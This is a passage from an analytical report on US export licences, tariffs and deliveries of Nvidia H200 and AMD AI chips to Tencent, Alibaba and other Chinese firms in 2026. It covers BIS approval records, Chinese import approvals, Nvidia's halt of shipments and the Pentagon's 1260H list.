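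Business Today reports that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026. If the declared value of the imports equalled that revenue, the duty came to about $600 million.

### Why a tariff?

A direct charge on the exports would have met the same objections as the 15% revenue share of 2025. The Constitution bans export taxes, and the Export Control Reform Act bans fees "in connection with" licence applications.

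Trump first asked for half of Nvidia's profits on the H200 sales, according to Meeks's account in Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*. Meeks says the administration devised the tariff after Teter objected that the company could not lawfully hand over such a share. Meeks opposes the policy and was describing closed-door testimony, so his account calls for some caution. But the tariff's design fits it well, because the bands closely surround the two chips that BIS named in its licensing rule and the exemptions cover nearly every American use.

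### Is the tariff legal?

One criticism of the tariff is that Section 232 does not authorise it. The government justifies it by saying that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips. Yet the tariff spares most chips that Americans import for their own use and falls on chips that enter the country only to be tested and sent to China. The Congressional Research Service observes that the law provides for tariffs as a way to adjust imports, whereas the government might be adjusting imports to collect a tariff.

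Supporters of the duty can reply that sellers could avoid it by making the chips in the United States, which is a stated aim of the proclamation. Some American users might also have to pay it. GHY's *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariff on Semiconductors Under Section 232* reports that customs guidance describes the data-centre exemption as covering sites with more than 100 megawatts of new load, so smaller sites might not qualify. Precedent also gives the government some support. The Supreme Court allowed import licence fees under Section 232 in 1976. In February 2026, when it held that a different emergency law did not authorise tariffs, it noted that Section 232 does authorise duties.

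The tariff may also conflict with the ban on licence fees. Dong, who works for the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that it is simply a licence fee collected by customs instead of the licensing office. The government can answer that some chips could be licensed without owing the tariff. A licensed chip made in the United States would owe nothing. The older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but too little memory bandwidth to be taxed, so it could qualify for case-by-case review without incurring the duty. No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban, and the words "in connection with" could cover charges imposed under another law.

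The 25% duty also raises a question under the Constitution's ban on export taxes. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exported goods, because they burdened the act of exporting. But it has upheld a general income tax on a company that mostly exported, because the tax did not single out exports. The government's best argument is that customs collects the duty when the chips enter the United States, and that it could in principle apply to chips that stay. But the chips enter the country only because BIS requires it before they can go to China.

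Sending the chips through the United States may have strengthened the constitutional case against the charge. Some decisions suggest that the constitutional ban on export taxes protects only goods shipped from American soil. Dong notes that the government could therefore have defended the 15% share on H20s on the grounds that they went to China from abroad. H200s, however, leave from the United States. The government also can't easily call the duty a fee for the testing or the licence review, because courts expect such a fee to match the cost of the service, and the duty rises with the value of the chips.

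On the whole, the critics are more convincing about the tariff's purpose. It is less certain that a court would look past the tariff's form, and a court may never have to decide. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because if they won, the government could stop granting licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but to obtain company records, not to end the arrangement.

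Dong thinks others could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, and American buyers facing longer waits. States might also have a claim, because a charge that lowers Nvidia's profits also lowers the state tax it pays. Each would have to show a concrete injury, which is harder now that Nvidia has stopped shipping.

The tariff could still change. Commerce was due to report to Trump by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that he could decide whether to alter the duty. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported that by late August the government had published no such review and the data-centre exemption still stood. In September Lutnick said that a broader chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor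 Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. A tariff that also applied to many chips for American use would be easier to defend as a genuine import measure.

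## What do the published records show for Tencent and Alibaba?

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved two sales to Tencent and one to Alibaba. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips to each company, and AMD could sell another 75,000 to a Tencent subsidiary. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the sellers, buyers and approved quantities from the bureau's tables.

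| Seller | Buyer named | Chips requested | Chips approved | Status on 11 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Tencent Technology | 75,000 or 445,000 (accounts differ) | 75,000 | Approved, not shipped |
| AMD | Orient Power Holdings, a Tencent subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 | Approved, not shipped |
| Nvidia | Alibaba Group | about 950,000, counting every request for Alibaba | 75,000 | Approved, not shipped |

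Mathur calls the subsidiary Orient Power Holdings Limited, while EconoTimes uses "Oriental" instead of "Orient". The choice of buyer matters because chip transfers within China are limited. Unless AMD's application also named other Tencent companies as users, Orient Power could not simply pass the chips on to them.

AMD almost certainly had no licence to sell to Alibaba by 11 May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee put Alibaba's total at 75,000 chips, and Nvidia's licence accounts for all of them.

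The reported chip totals also suggest that AMD had no approval to supply Alibaba. EconoTimes lists four AMD approvals of 75,000 chips each, for Tencent, ByteDance, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the short-video company Kuaishou. Subtracting those 300,000 chips from the overall 879,868 leaves 579,868, which matches the roughly 580,000 Nvidia chips that the Washington Post reported and leaves no room for a fifth AMD sale of that size. The published accounts don't make clear whether AMD ever asked to supply Alibaba.

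### Why Tencent seems to have done better

BIS approved everything that sellers requested for Tencent, but only about 8% of what they requested for Alibaba, according to Eastland and Ford. This difference may not reflect a preference for Tencent, because Nvidia's licence allows 75,000 chips for each company, which is also the cap that officials had settled on for each buyer.

In the known results, when BIS accepted a buyer, it approved the quantity requested or 75,000 chips from each seller, whichever was smaller. It approved all 43,000 chips requested for Baidu, the search and AI company, and all 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. If this pattern holds, BIS would have approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba whether Nvidia requested 75,000 or 750,000. The percentages approved therefore mostly reflect how much each seller requested. Tencent was approved for twice as many chips as Alibaba because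 it also had a licensed purchase from AMD.

Tencent also probably did not get everything it wanted. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), the committee highlighted an application Nvidia made on 19 December 2025 to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent. J News Network is a small Ohio outlet and credits the story to an "Automated Staff Reporter", so its figure would be weak evidence on its own. But the date is plausible, because it falls eleven days after Trump announced the H200 policy and almost four weeks before the January rule. At that point Nvidia had no published conditions to follow, and the idea of a 75,000-chip cap had not yet come up.

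A remark by the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, gives the larger figure some support. When his committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on chip exports, in January, Mast said that companies like Nvidia wanted to sell "millions" of AI chips to firms like Alibaba and Tencent, according to W.Media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*. Requests for 950,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent would total only 1.1 million. Replacing Tencent's 75,000 Nvidia chips with 445,000 raises the total to about 1.5 million. Mast was arguing for his own bill and may have had other buyers in mind, so his remark doesn't settle which figure is right.

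Both accounts of Tencent's request could be right. Nvidia may have reduced its application after learning of the cap, or filed a new one for 75,000 chips. Eastland and Ford would then be correct that BIS granted the request in full, although Tencent received only about a sixth of the Nvidia chips in the original application. Counting AMD's 75,000, BIS would have approved 150,000 of 520,000 chips, or 29%, which is still a much larger share than Alibaba's.

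### Alibaba's requests for South-East Asia

Part of Alibaba's shortfall comes from refused applications rather than the cap. BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) from the news aggregator HeadTopics, which doesn't give separate figures for the two companies. The report is consistent with the Malaysian application that The Business Times described in March.

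Sellers requested about 875,000 more chips for Alibaba than BIS approved, so Alibaba's part of the 1.1 million can't be larger than that, and ByteDance's must be at least 225,000. If, for illustration, the two companies had split the 1.1 million evenly, Alibaba would have wanted 550,000 chips for South-East Asia and about 400,000 for mainland China. BIS would then have approved 19% of the chips requested for the mainland, compared with 8% of all those requested for Alibaba. Any large overseas share would make the 8% figure a poor guide to how BIS treated Alibaba's plans inside China.

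The overseas requests were unlikely to be approved because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned sites abroad. That presumption would have applied even to a Chinese company with a clean record.

Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had already paid about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power across South-East Asia from Megaspeed and other companies, according to Reuters reporting cited in Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*. Megaspeed's records also mention infrastructure projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, the three countries named in the refused applications. The export applications were for the chips themselves rather than rented computing power. Alibaba's plans for the region may explain why its requests were so much larger than Tencent's.

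### The two companies' share of the total

BIS approved 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips that sellers had applied to export, or 25.5%. The approvals came from 21 applications. This fits the May report that the US had cleared about ten Chinese firms, because sellers file the applications, so a firm that buys from both Nvidia and AMD appears at least twice. Mathur also mentions Semsotai USA alongside Nvidia and AMD. Semsotai is probably a reseller, since it designed neither of the two chips.

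In the table below, a dash means the published accounts give no figure. The row above the total is calculated by subtraction, assuming that AMD's four known approvals are its only ones.

| Buyer | Requested | Approved from Nvidia | Approved from AMD | Share of all approved chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 or 520,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 | 17.0% |
| ByteDance | – | 75,000 | 75,000 | 17.0% |
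| DiDi | – | 24,780 | 75,000 | 11.3% |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | 0 | 8.5% |
| Kuaishou | – | – | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 0 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Not attributed above | – | 283,088 | 0 | 32.2% |
| All buyers | 3,444,160 | 579,868 | 300,000 | 100% |

Tencent and Alibaba together account for about a quarter of the approved chips. Alibaba has a much larger share of the requests than of the approvals, with 28% of all the chips that sellers wanted to export and about a third of those that BIS did not approve. DiDi, which is not well known for large AI models, got a bigger allotment than Alibaba because it had licensed purchases from both Nvidia and AMD.

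*Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, a New York Times report by Dhar that The Business Times carried, correctly gives 3.4 million as the number of chips in the applications. But the subheading wrongly gives that number, which is almost four times the total above, as the number of chips that Commerce approved.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took the approval rate of one in four as a sign that officials had not approved everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But Meeks said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny".

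The approval rate is weak evidence for either view. If the 3.4 million includes the 1.1 million chips for South-East Asia, BIS approved about 38% of the remainder. A cap also reduces a large request without requiring officials to look more closely at the buyer. If Nvidia had requested twice as many chips for Alibaba, the overall approval rate would have fallen to 20%, and BIS would have looked stricter without doing anything differently. Judging the scrutiny would require knowing what officials checked and why they rejected some buyers.

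### How confidential records became public

Export licence records are normally confidential, as Korea JoongAng Daily notes. They contain commercial information that competitors would want, such as who is buying, from whom and how much. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects this information from general disclosure but gives Congress a way to see it.

Commerce must give licensing information to the chairman or senior minority member of the responsible committee on request. Congressman Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used this right to demand information from BIS about the administration's plan to approve AI chip sales to China, according to Meeks's office.

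The Act forbids a committee to disclose confidential licensing information unless the full committee decides that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". Goel (2026), in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, quotes this test as the committee's justification for publishing the records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) credits the chairman with the disclosure, but Inquisitr reports that committee members voted on 19 November to make the documents public. Meeks also supported openness, saying that the public deserved to know how the government decided to sell technology to China, according to Dhar.

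The release came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that allegation, China rejects it, and Mint reports that nobody has proved it. He returned to the job after 11 days. Mast had been talking about the size of Nvidia's requests since January, so the timing probably had more to do with the pressure on Nvidia and Commerce in November than with anything new in the records.

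The committee published two documents. BIS compiled the first, which contains the tables of applications and decisions. The second is the committee's own summary of the cases that worried its members. Most news reports drew on the summary, which gives totals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because the Pentagon lists them as Chinese military companies. Those totals leave out ByteDance, which had as many licensed chips as Tencent.

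### Gaps in the records

The tables end on 11 May, but Reuters reported further approved buyers in July. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the review and licensing process took more than half a year. Half a year from Trump's announcement on 8 December is early June, four weeks after the last entry. Rizzo may have been including earlier talks with the government, but BIS may also have approved or amended licences after 11 May. The totals for Tencent and Alibaba are therefore as of 11 May. Either company could have received more later, though no published account reports that either did.

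News reports disagree about whether the records identify the chips. Eastland and Ford write that the document does not specify which chips the approved firms had applied to buy. Dhar and J News Network say the approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The most likely explanation is that BIS compiled the tables for the H200 and comparable chips as a group, and that each entry gives the seller and quantity but not the model.

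If so, the chip models are inferred, with an Nvidia entry taken to mean H200s and an AMD entry taken to mean MI325Xs. This is reasonable because BIS named those two chips when it changed its policy. But part of an Nvidia order could be for the older H100, which would also have qualified for case-by-case review.

According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated as "low" the risk that the chips might end up with someone other than the licensed buyer. The ratings are of little use because they do not distinguish between buyers. Nvidia gave this rating in its April request to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a company that Dhar links to Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation over possible chip smuggling. Nvidia says that it never shipped an H200 to that company and never will. Applications that named suspected front companies as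 possible installers of the chips also had the "low" rating.

The published accounts do not give the reasons for each decision. BIS told CNBC that several agencies took part in the decisions and that it had given Congress details of both approved and rejected applications. The accounts contain little about which agency recommended what, or whether anyone objected to Tencent or Alibaba. They also do not show how many of the 2.56 million chips that were not approved BIS had refused by 11 May, and how many were still under review. HeadTopics says that BIS rejected most of the requested chips, which would mean at least 1.7 million.

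### The earlier releases

In October 2021 the committee had already released licensing data for Huawei and for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, both of which were under US trade restrictions. According to Bloomberg, BIS had approved 301 licences for their suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, worth a combined total of almost $103 billion. Michael McCaul, then the committee's senior Republican, said he wanted more transparency and stricter enforcement.

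BIS said that the existence of approved licences was not enough to judge its policy or to learn what the two companies were receiving. It warned that an "arbitrary snapshot in time" could politicise licensing and misrepresent the national security decisions of the four departments involved.

McCaul had become chairman by the next release, in 2023. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies* calls that disclosure a bipartisan action. McCaul called it unacceptable that BIS had approved more than $23 billion worth of licences for blacklisted Chinese companies, and said the technology was going to China's surveillance and military efforts. He treated the value of the licences as technology on its way to China, a reading BIS had warned against two years earlier.

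BIS was defending its own decisions in 2021, but it was right to distinguish licences from exports. A seller can apply for more than it expects to sell, and the total includes the full value of the licence from the day BIS grants it. The average licence in the 2021 release was worth about $340 million, and the total doesn't show how much the suppliers delivered.

The 2026 tables partly resolve the earlier objection. They give quantities for named buyers and list requests as well as approvals, so outsiders can see where BIS cut an order. Commerce's response had also changed. A spokesman told the New York Times that the disclosure was evidence of the department's transparency with Congress. But the tables still show only what had been requested and approved at one point in time.

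## How many of the chips reached Tencent and Alibaba?

By August 2026 Tencent had received about 10,000 Nvidia H200s in mainland China, of the 75,000 that Nvidia was licensed to sell it. No delivery to Alibaba has become public, and neither has any delivery of the AMD chips licensed for Tencent. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them to China.

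For most of the year the main obstacle was in Beijing.

### China's approval process

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, decides on each purchase of H200s separately. A company such as Tencent therefore needs the NDRC's approval as well as the US licence to bring an order into mainland China.

Chinese officials began working out their position as soon as Trump announced the policy in December 2025. The NDRC and the industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many H200s they wanted and what for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, citing the technology publication The Information. The officials were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips. A company wanting H200s might have to show it was also buying from Huawei or its smaller rival Cambricon.

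At that point, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, but Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters reporting relayed in ServerNews' Russian article *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*.

In January 2026 Beijing cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The US licensed 225,000 Nvidia chips for the same three companies, so on paper it was the stricter of the two governments. But China's NDRC still had to approve every order, and for months it approved almost none. Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

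In July The Information reported that Beijing had eased its restrictions slightly, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models. The total might be under 200,000 chips, less than half the January figure, and officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for running finished models, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Treating training differently makes sense as industrial policy, because Chinese developers increasingly run their models on domestic chips but still depend on Nvidia to train them.

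### Why Beijing held back

The reason most often given is protection of Chinese chipmakers. The H200 was an attractive purchase. ServerNews gives a price of about 1.5 million yuan ($214,000) for a module of eight, compared with 1.2 million yuan for eight of the much weaker H20s. If Alibaba and Tencent could buy as many H200s as they wanted, they would have less reason to order Huawei's chips or adapt software to them.

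Chinese officials also worry about dependence on American technology. Washington has three times since 2022 cut off chips that Chinese companies were buying, and it could revoke the H200 licences as well. A cloud company that built its data centres around the H200 would depend on those licences staying in force.

Suspicion of the chips themselves may be a third motive. Every licensed H200 has to pass through the United States for testing before it goes to China, and China's cyberspace regulator had already raised security concerns about the H20, which was not routed through the United States. This motive probably mattered less than the other two. It would be odd for the NDRC to let the country's largest internet companies train their models on even a small number of the chips if it seriously believed that someone had tampered with them. Concern for domestic industry explains partial approvals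 much better.

### The count at each date

| Date in 2026 | Tencent | Alibaba | Chinese buyers generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | None shipped | None shipped | None shipped under the licences |
| 14 July | – | – | "Minimal" exports, according to Kessler |
| August | About 10,000 H200s delivered | No delivery reported | About 10,000 delivered to ByteDance as well |
| November | No newer figure | No delivery reported | About 10,000 H200s each for several unnamed companies |

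The first two rows show shipments and the last two show deliveries. Kessler told Congress how much had shipped under US licences, which his bureau can track, not how much had cleared Chinese customs.

Tom's Hardware reports that the August figure comes from two people who spoke to the Financial Times. They said Tencent and ByteDance had each taken about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had just told Chinese customers that they could order H200 servers again, though each order still needed the NDRC's approval.

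Tencent's 10,000 chips are 13% of the 75,000 that the House committee's records give for its Nvidia licence, and just under 7% of the 150,000 licensed for it from both makers. The Financial Times put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000, in which case the share would be 10%.

Even 10,000 H200s would be useful to Tencent. On the assumptions used earlier for Alibaba's full allotment, they could do about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is enough for roughly six training runs the size of Qwen3-235B's, but far fewer operations than the largest American runs use.

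In the November story that CNA carried, Reuters reported that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. This figure is based on one person's account and probably includes the August deliveries to Tencent and ByteDance, so adding the figures from the two reports would count the same chips twice.

### Was Alibaba one of the recipients?

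Alibaba may have been among the recipients. It is a major internet company, was one of the three cleared in January, and was among those that officials reportedly told in July to expect limited permission. The word "several" also suggests at least one recipient besides Tencent and ByteDance.

But the person who spoke to Reuters named no companies, and Alibaba did not respond to the agency's questions. The August report named two of the three companies cleared in January, leaving out Alibaba. The July report isn't much of a guide either, because it did not name Tencent, which received its chips within weeks. Baidu and Kuaishou also had US approval and could fit the description.

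No chips are known to have reached Alibaba, but it could have received about 10,000. That would be 13% of the Nvidia chips it was licensed to buy, the same share as Tencent received.

Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had also reached China outside this process, through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they didn't say how many or who bought them. Prices suggest that buyers were short of chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Few buyers would have paid that if the NDRC had been approving large orders.

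Reuters reported in October that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. By comparison, all 225,000 H200s covered by their licences would cost about $6 billion at the price quoted in December.

### Why Hong Kong could not absorb the chips

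Beijing wanted Tencent and Alibaba to keep most of their licensed H200s off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. This would have let the companies use some American computing power without opening the mainland market to it. But electricity and space in Hong Kong were limited. The city has 47 data centres with a total capacity of about 581 megawatts, according to Hong Kong Free Press figures cited by Tom's Hardware.

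An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the stockpile reported in November would need:

600,000 chips ÷ 8 × 10 kilowatts = 750 megawatts

That is 29% more than the combined capacity of all Hong Kong's data centres, and banks, telecoms companies and other tenants already use much of that capacity. With cooling included, the city's data centres draw an average of 1.62 watts from the grid for each watt that reaches the computers, which brings the total to about 1,215 megawatts.

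The Nvidia chips licensed for Tencent and Alibaba alone would need about 188 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is nearly a third of Hong Kong's capacity. A new cluster of data centres in the north of the territory should help, but it isn't due to open until 2029.

The stockpile seems to have grown during the autumn. In August Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers. The later figure of 600,000, which two people gave Reuters, covers only chips stored in Hong Kong. It slightly exceeds the 580,000 or so Nvidia chips that BIS had licensed for all Chinese buyers by 11 May. Rounding or the further approvals reported in July could explain the difference.

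### What Nvidia's revenue adds

Nvidia's accounts allow a second estimate of the number of chips, one that doesn't rely on anonymous sources. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that shipments to China of Hopper data-centre products (the generation that includes the H200) made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. Data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million. At the price ServerNews gives for Chinese customers, about $27,000 per H200, that is fewer than 33,000 chips, which is consistent with Kessler's testimony.

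The next quarter was much bigger. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. Nvidia put its total data-centre revenue for the quarter at $107.6 billion, so China's Hopper purchases were about 2% of it. Dividing by the same price gives:

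$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

The 89,000 figure is more than four times the 20,000 chips that Tencent and ByteDance had reportedly received by August. If each buyer got 10,000 chips, there would have to be about nine buyers, which is a lot for "several major Chinese internet companies".

A higher price could account for part of the gap. The $27,000 figure dates from December 2025, before the 25% tariff, and it depended on the size of the order. At $35,000 a chip, the revenue would cover 69,000 chips. But price can't account for all of it. If Nvidia had sold only 20,000 chips, each would have cost $120,000, which is more than buyers on the unofficial market were paying for a complete server, divided by the number of chips in it.

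The revenue may also include other chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* lists both as chips that Nvidia may sell to vetted Chinese companies. News reports that call the whole sum H200 revenue claim more than Kress did. The 25% duty would not have applied to any H20s in the total, so the earlier estimate of $600 million may be too high.

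Alternatively, Nvidia may have sold chips that never got past Hong Kong. A company normally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, which could happen at a Hong Kong warehouse. Nvidia groups Hong Kong with China in its regional revenue figures, and Kress may have used the same definition. Tencent could then own more H200s than it has on the mainland, and the sales figure would overstate deliveries to the mainland, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

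Nvidia's Hopper revenue from China over the two quarters was under $3.3 billion, enough for at most about 122,000 H200s at $27,000 each. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $16.2 billion at that price. Nvidia had therefore not yet sold most of the stockpile, unless it sold many of the chips to distributors and left those sales out of its China figures.

Nvidia (2026) reports $7.88 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for the quarter to 26 July, but at least $7 billion of it was not from Hopper shipments to China. The figure covers all Nvidia's products, including graphics cards. Nvidia also assigns this revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, and warns that the goods may go somewhere else. Dividing the full $7.88 billion by $27,000 a chip would therefore give far too high an estimate of H200 shipments to China, at 292,000.

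### AMD's half of Tencent's allotment

Much less is known about the 75,000 MI325Xs that AMD may sell to Tencent's subsidiary. The August and November reports of deliveries cover only the H200.

AMD's overall results are weak evidence of how many chips Tencent received. AMD (2026) reported revenue of $11.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, of which 58%, or about $6.7 billion, came from data centres. If we assume that an MI325X cost Tencent as much as an H200, the full order of 75,000 would bring in about $2 billion, or 30% of that data-centre revenue. A sale that large would have been hard to overlook, so AMD is unlikely to have delivered the whole order by the end of June. A batch of 10,000 would be worth about $270 million, or 4%, and could easily have gone unnoticed.

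AMD's sales of the MI308, the weaker chip it made for China, don't count towards Tencent's licence. AMD (2025) reported no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter of 2025, although the US government had already said it would allow them again. Nvidia's sales didn't quickly follow US permission either.

### Why did Nvidia stop?

On the 17 November call, Kress said "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

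Kress also said that Nvidia's sales forecast included no licensed Hopper products, but this matters less than the news that shipments had stopped. In August Nvidia had likewise assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for the coming quarter, and then it sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) quotes the same assumption in the November forecast, which was for $130 billion of revenue, give or take 3%. That margin is $3.9 billion, so another $2.4 billion of Chinese sales would fit within it.

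Some observers point to politics in Washington. Huang, the main advocate of selling to China, had resigned five days earlier, and legislators of both parties were pressing Nvidia about its Chinese customers. On the day of the call, the company announced a board committee on national security and export controls, and its new chairman, Harvey Jones, said the next chief executive would have to navigate such issues "very carefully". Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia had little revenue to lose by doing so, only about 2% of its total.

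The rule Commerce announced on 16 November probably wasn't the direct cause, despite the timing, because it concerns data centres abroad, while the Hopper licences cover sales to China itself.

Others emphasize Beijing's role. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). China's refusal explains why so few chips arrived, but it is a less convincing explanation for why Nvidia stopped in November. Nvidia's Hopper sales to China had recently more than doubled from one quarter to the next, so the Chinese market was opening slightly when the company left.

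The stockpile may help to reconcile the two explanations. Nvidia had little reason to send more H200s to Hong Kong when 600,000 were already there, three times the maximum that Beijing was reportedly willing to let in. By stopping, Nvidia would have lost few sales in the short run and pleased its critics in Washington. It is unclear whether the halt also covers the chips already in Hong Kong. If Nvidia will still release them, Tencent and Alibaba could receive the rest of their H200s without another shipment from the United States.

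## How could companies on a Pentagon military list get licences?

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies restricts what the Pentagon buys, not what American companies export, so the Commerce Department could license chip sales to a company on it. Tencent was on the list throughout the months when Commerce approved the sales. The Pentagon added Alibaba in June 2026, after Commerce had approved its licence, although it had briefly posted a list that included Alibaba in February.

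### What the list does

The list is usually called 1260H, after the section of the defence authorisation act for 2021 that requires the Secretary of Defense to publish it every year until the end of 2030. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the test for listing in *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026). A company must sell, make or export something and operate directly or indirectly in the United States. It must also either have sufficient connections to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or count as a "military-civil fusion contributor".

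Military-civil fusion is the American term for Beijing's policy of passing civilian technology and research to the defence industry. Affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates technology companies, is enough for a company to count as a contributor, even if it sells nothing to the armed forces.

The Pentagon published three sentences of reasons for listing Tencent and Alibaba, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). It describes Tencent as "indirectly affiliated with the PLA". It describes Alibaba as indirectly affiliated with the state body that supervises government-owned companies, and as a military-civil fusion contributor because of its affiliation with the industry ministry. Only Tencent's entry mentions the PLA. The entries for Baidu and the AI company SenseTime are the same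 as Alibaba's apart from the name.

Before giving these short reasons, the Pentagon had explained its choices only in the withdrawn February version of the list, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026). It gave no public reason when it added Tencent in January 2025.

Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign, renew or extend contracts directly with listed companies. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) suggested the immediate effect might be small, given the kinds of companies on the list. From 2027 the Pentagon may not buy their products through third parties either. It also may not hire contractors whose lobbyists work for a listed company. Otherwise, being listed mostly damages a company's reputation, and Crowell & Moring's *New Year,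 Updated List* (2025) describes the list as primarily "name and shame".

Commerce runs the Entity List, which, unlike the Pentagon's list, restricts exports. News reports often call both a "blacklist". Eastland and Ford mean the Pentagon's list when they say Alibaba was not yet formally blacklisted. Business Standard's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 million in AI servers in China* uses "trade blacklist" for the Entity List, to which Commerce added the chip buyer Megaspeed in late November. Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) calls 1260H a "sanctions list". Readers of such reports could easily think that Commerce had licensed sales its own rules prohibited.

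### The rule that could have blocked a sale

A separate export rule covers military end users, which include China's armed forces, national police and intelligence bodies, and any company whose activities are intended to support military uses. BIS publishes some names but expects exporters to look for others themselves. Morrison Foerster note that in 2020 BIS called a company's presence on a forerunner of the 1260H list a "red flag", which obliged the seller to check whether the sale needed a licence. Holland & Knight (2026) also warn companies about this overlap between the Pentagon's list and the export rules.

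The red flag makes little difference for the H200, because every sale of the chip to China needs a licence anyway. The seller's certification that the chips are not for military use matters more, because a false statement voids the licence.

The certification covers how a buyer will use the chips, while the Pentagon's list is about the buyer's connections. A company with ties to a ministry may use its chips only to run a shopping site, and an army laboratory may rent chips from a company with no such ties. How Tencent's and Alibaba's chips are used depends partly on how well the companies screen their cloud customers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that the January rule required such screening.

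### When the Pentagon listed each company

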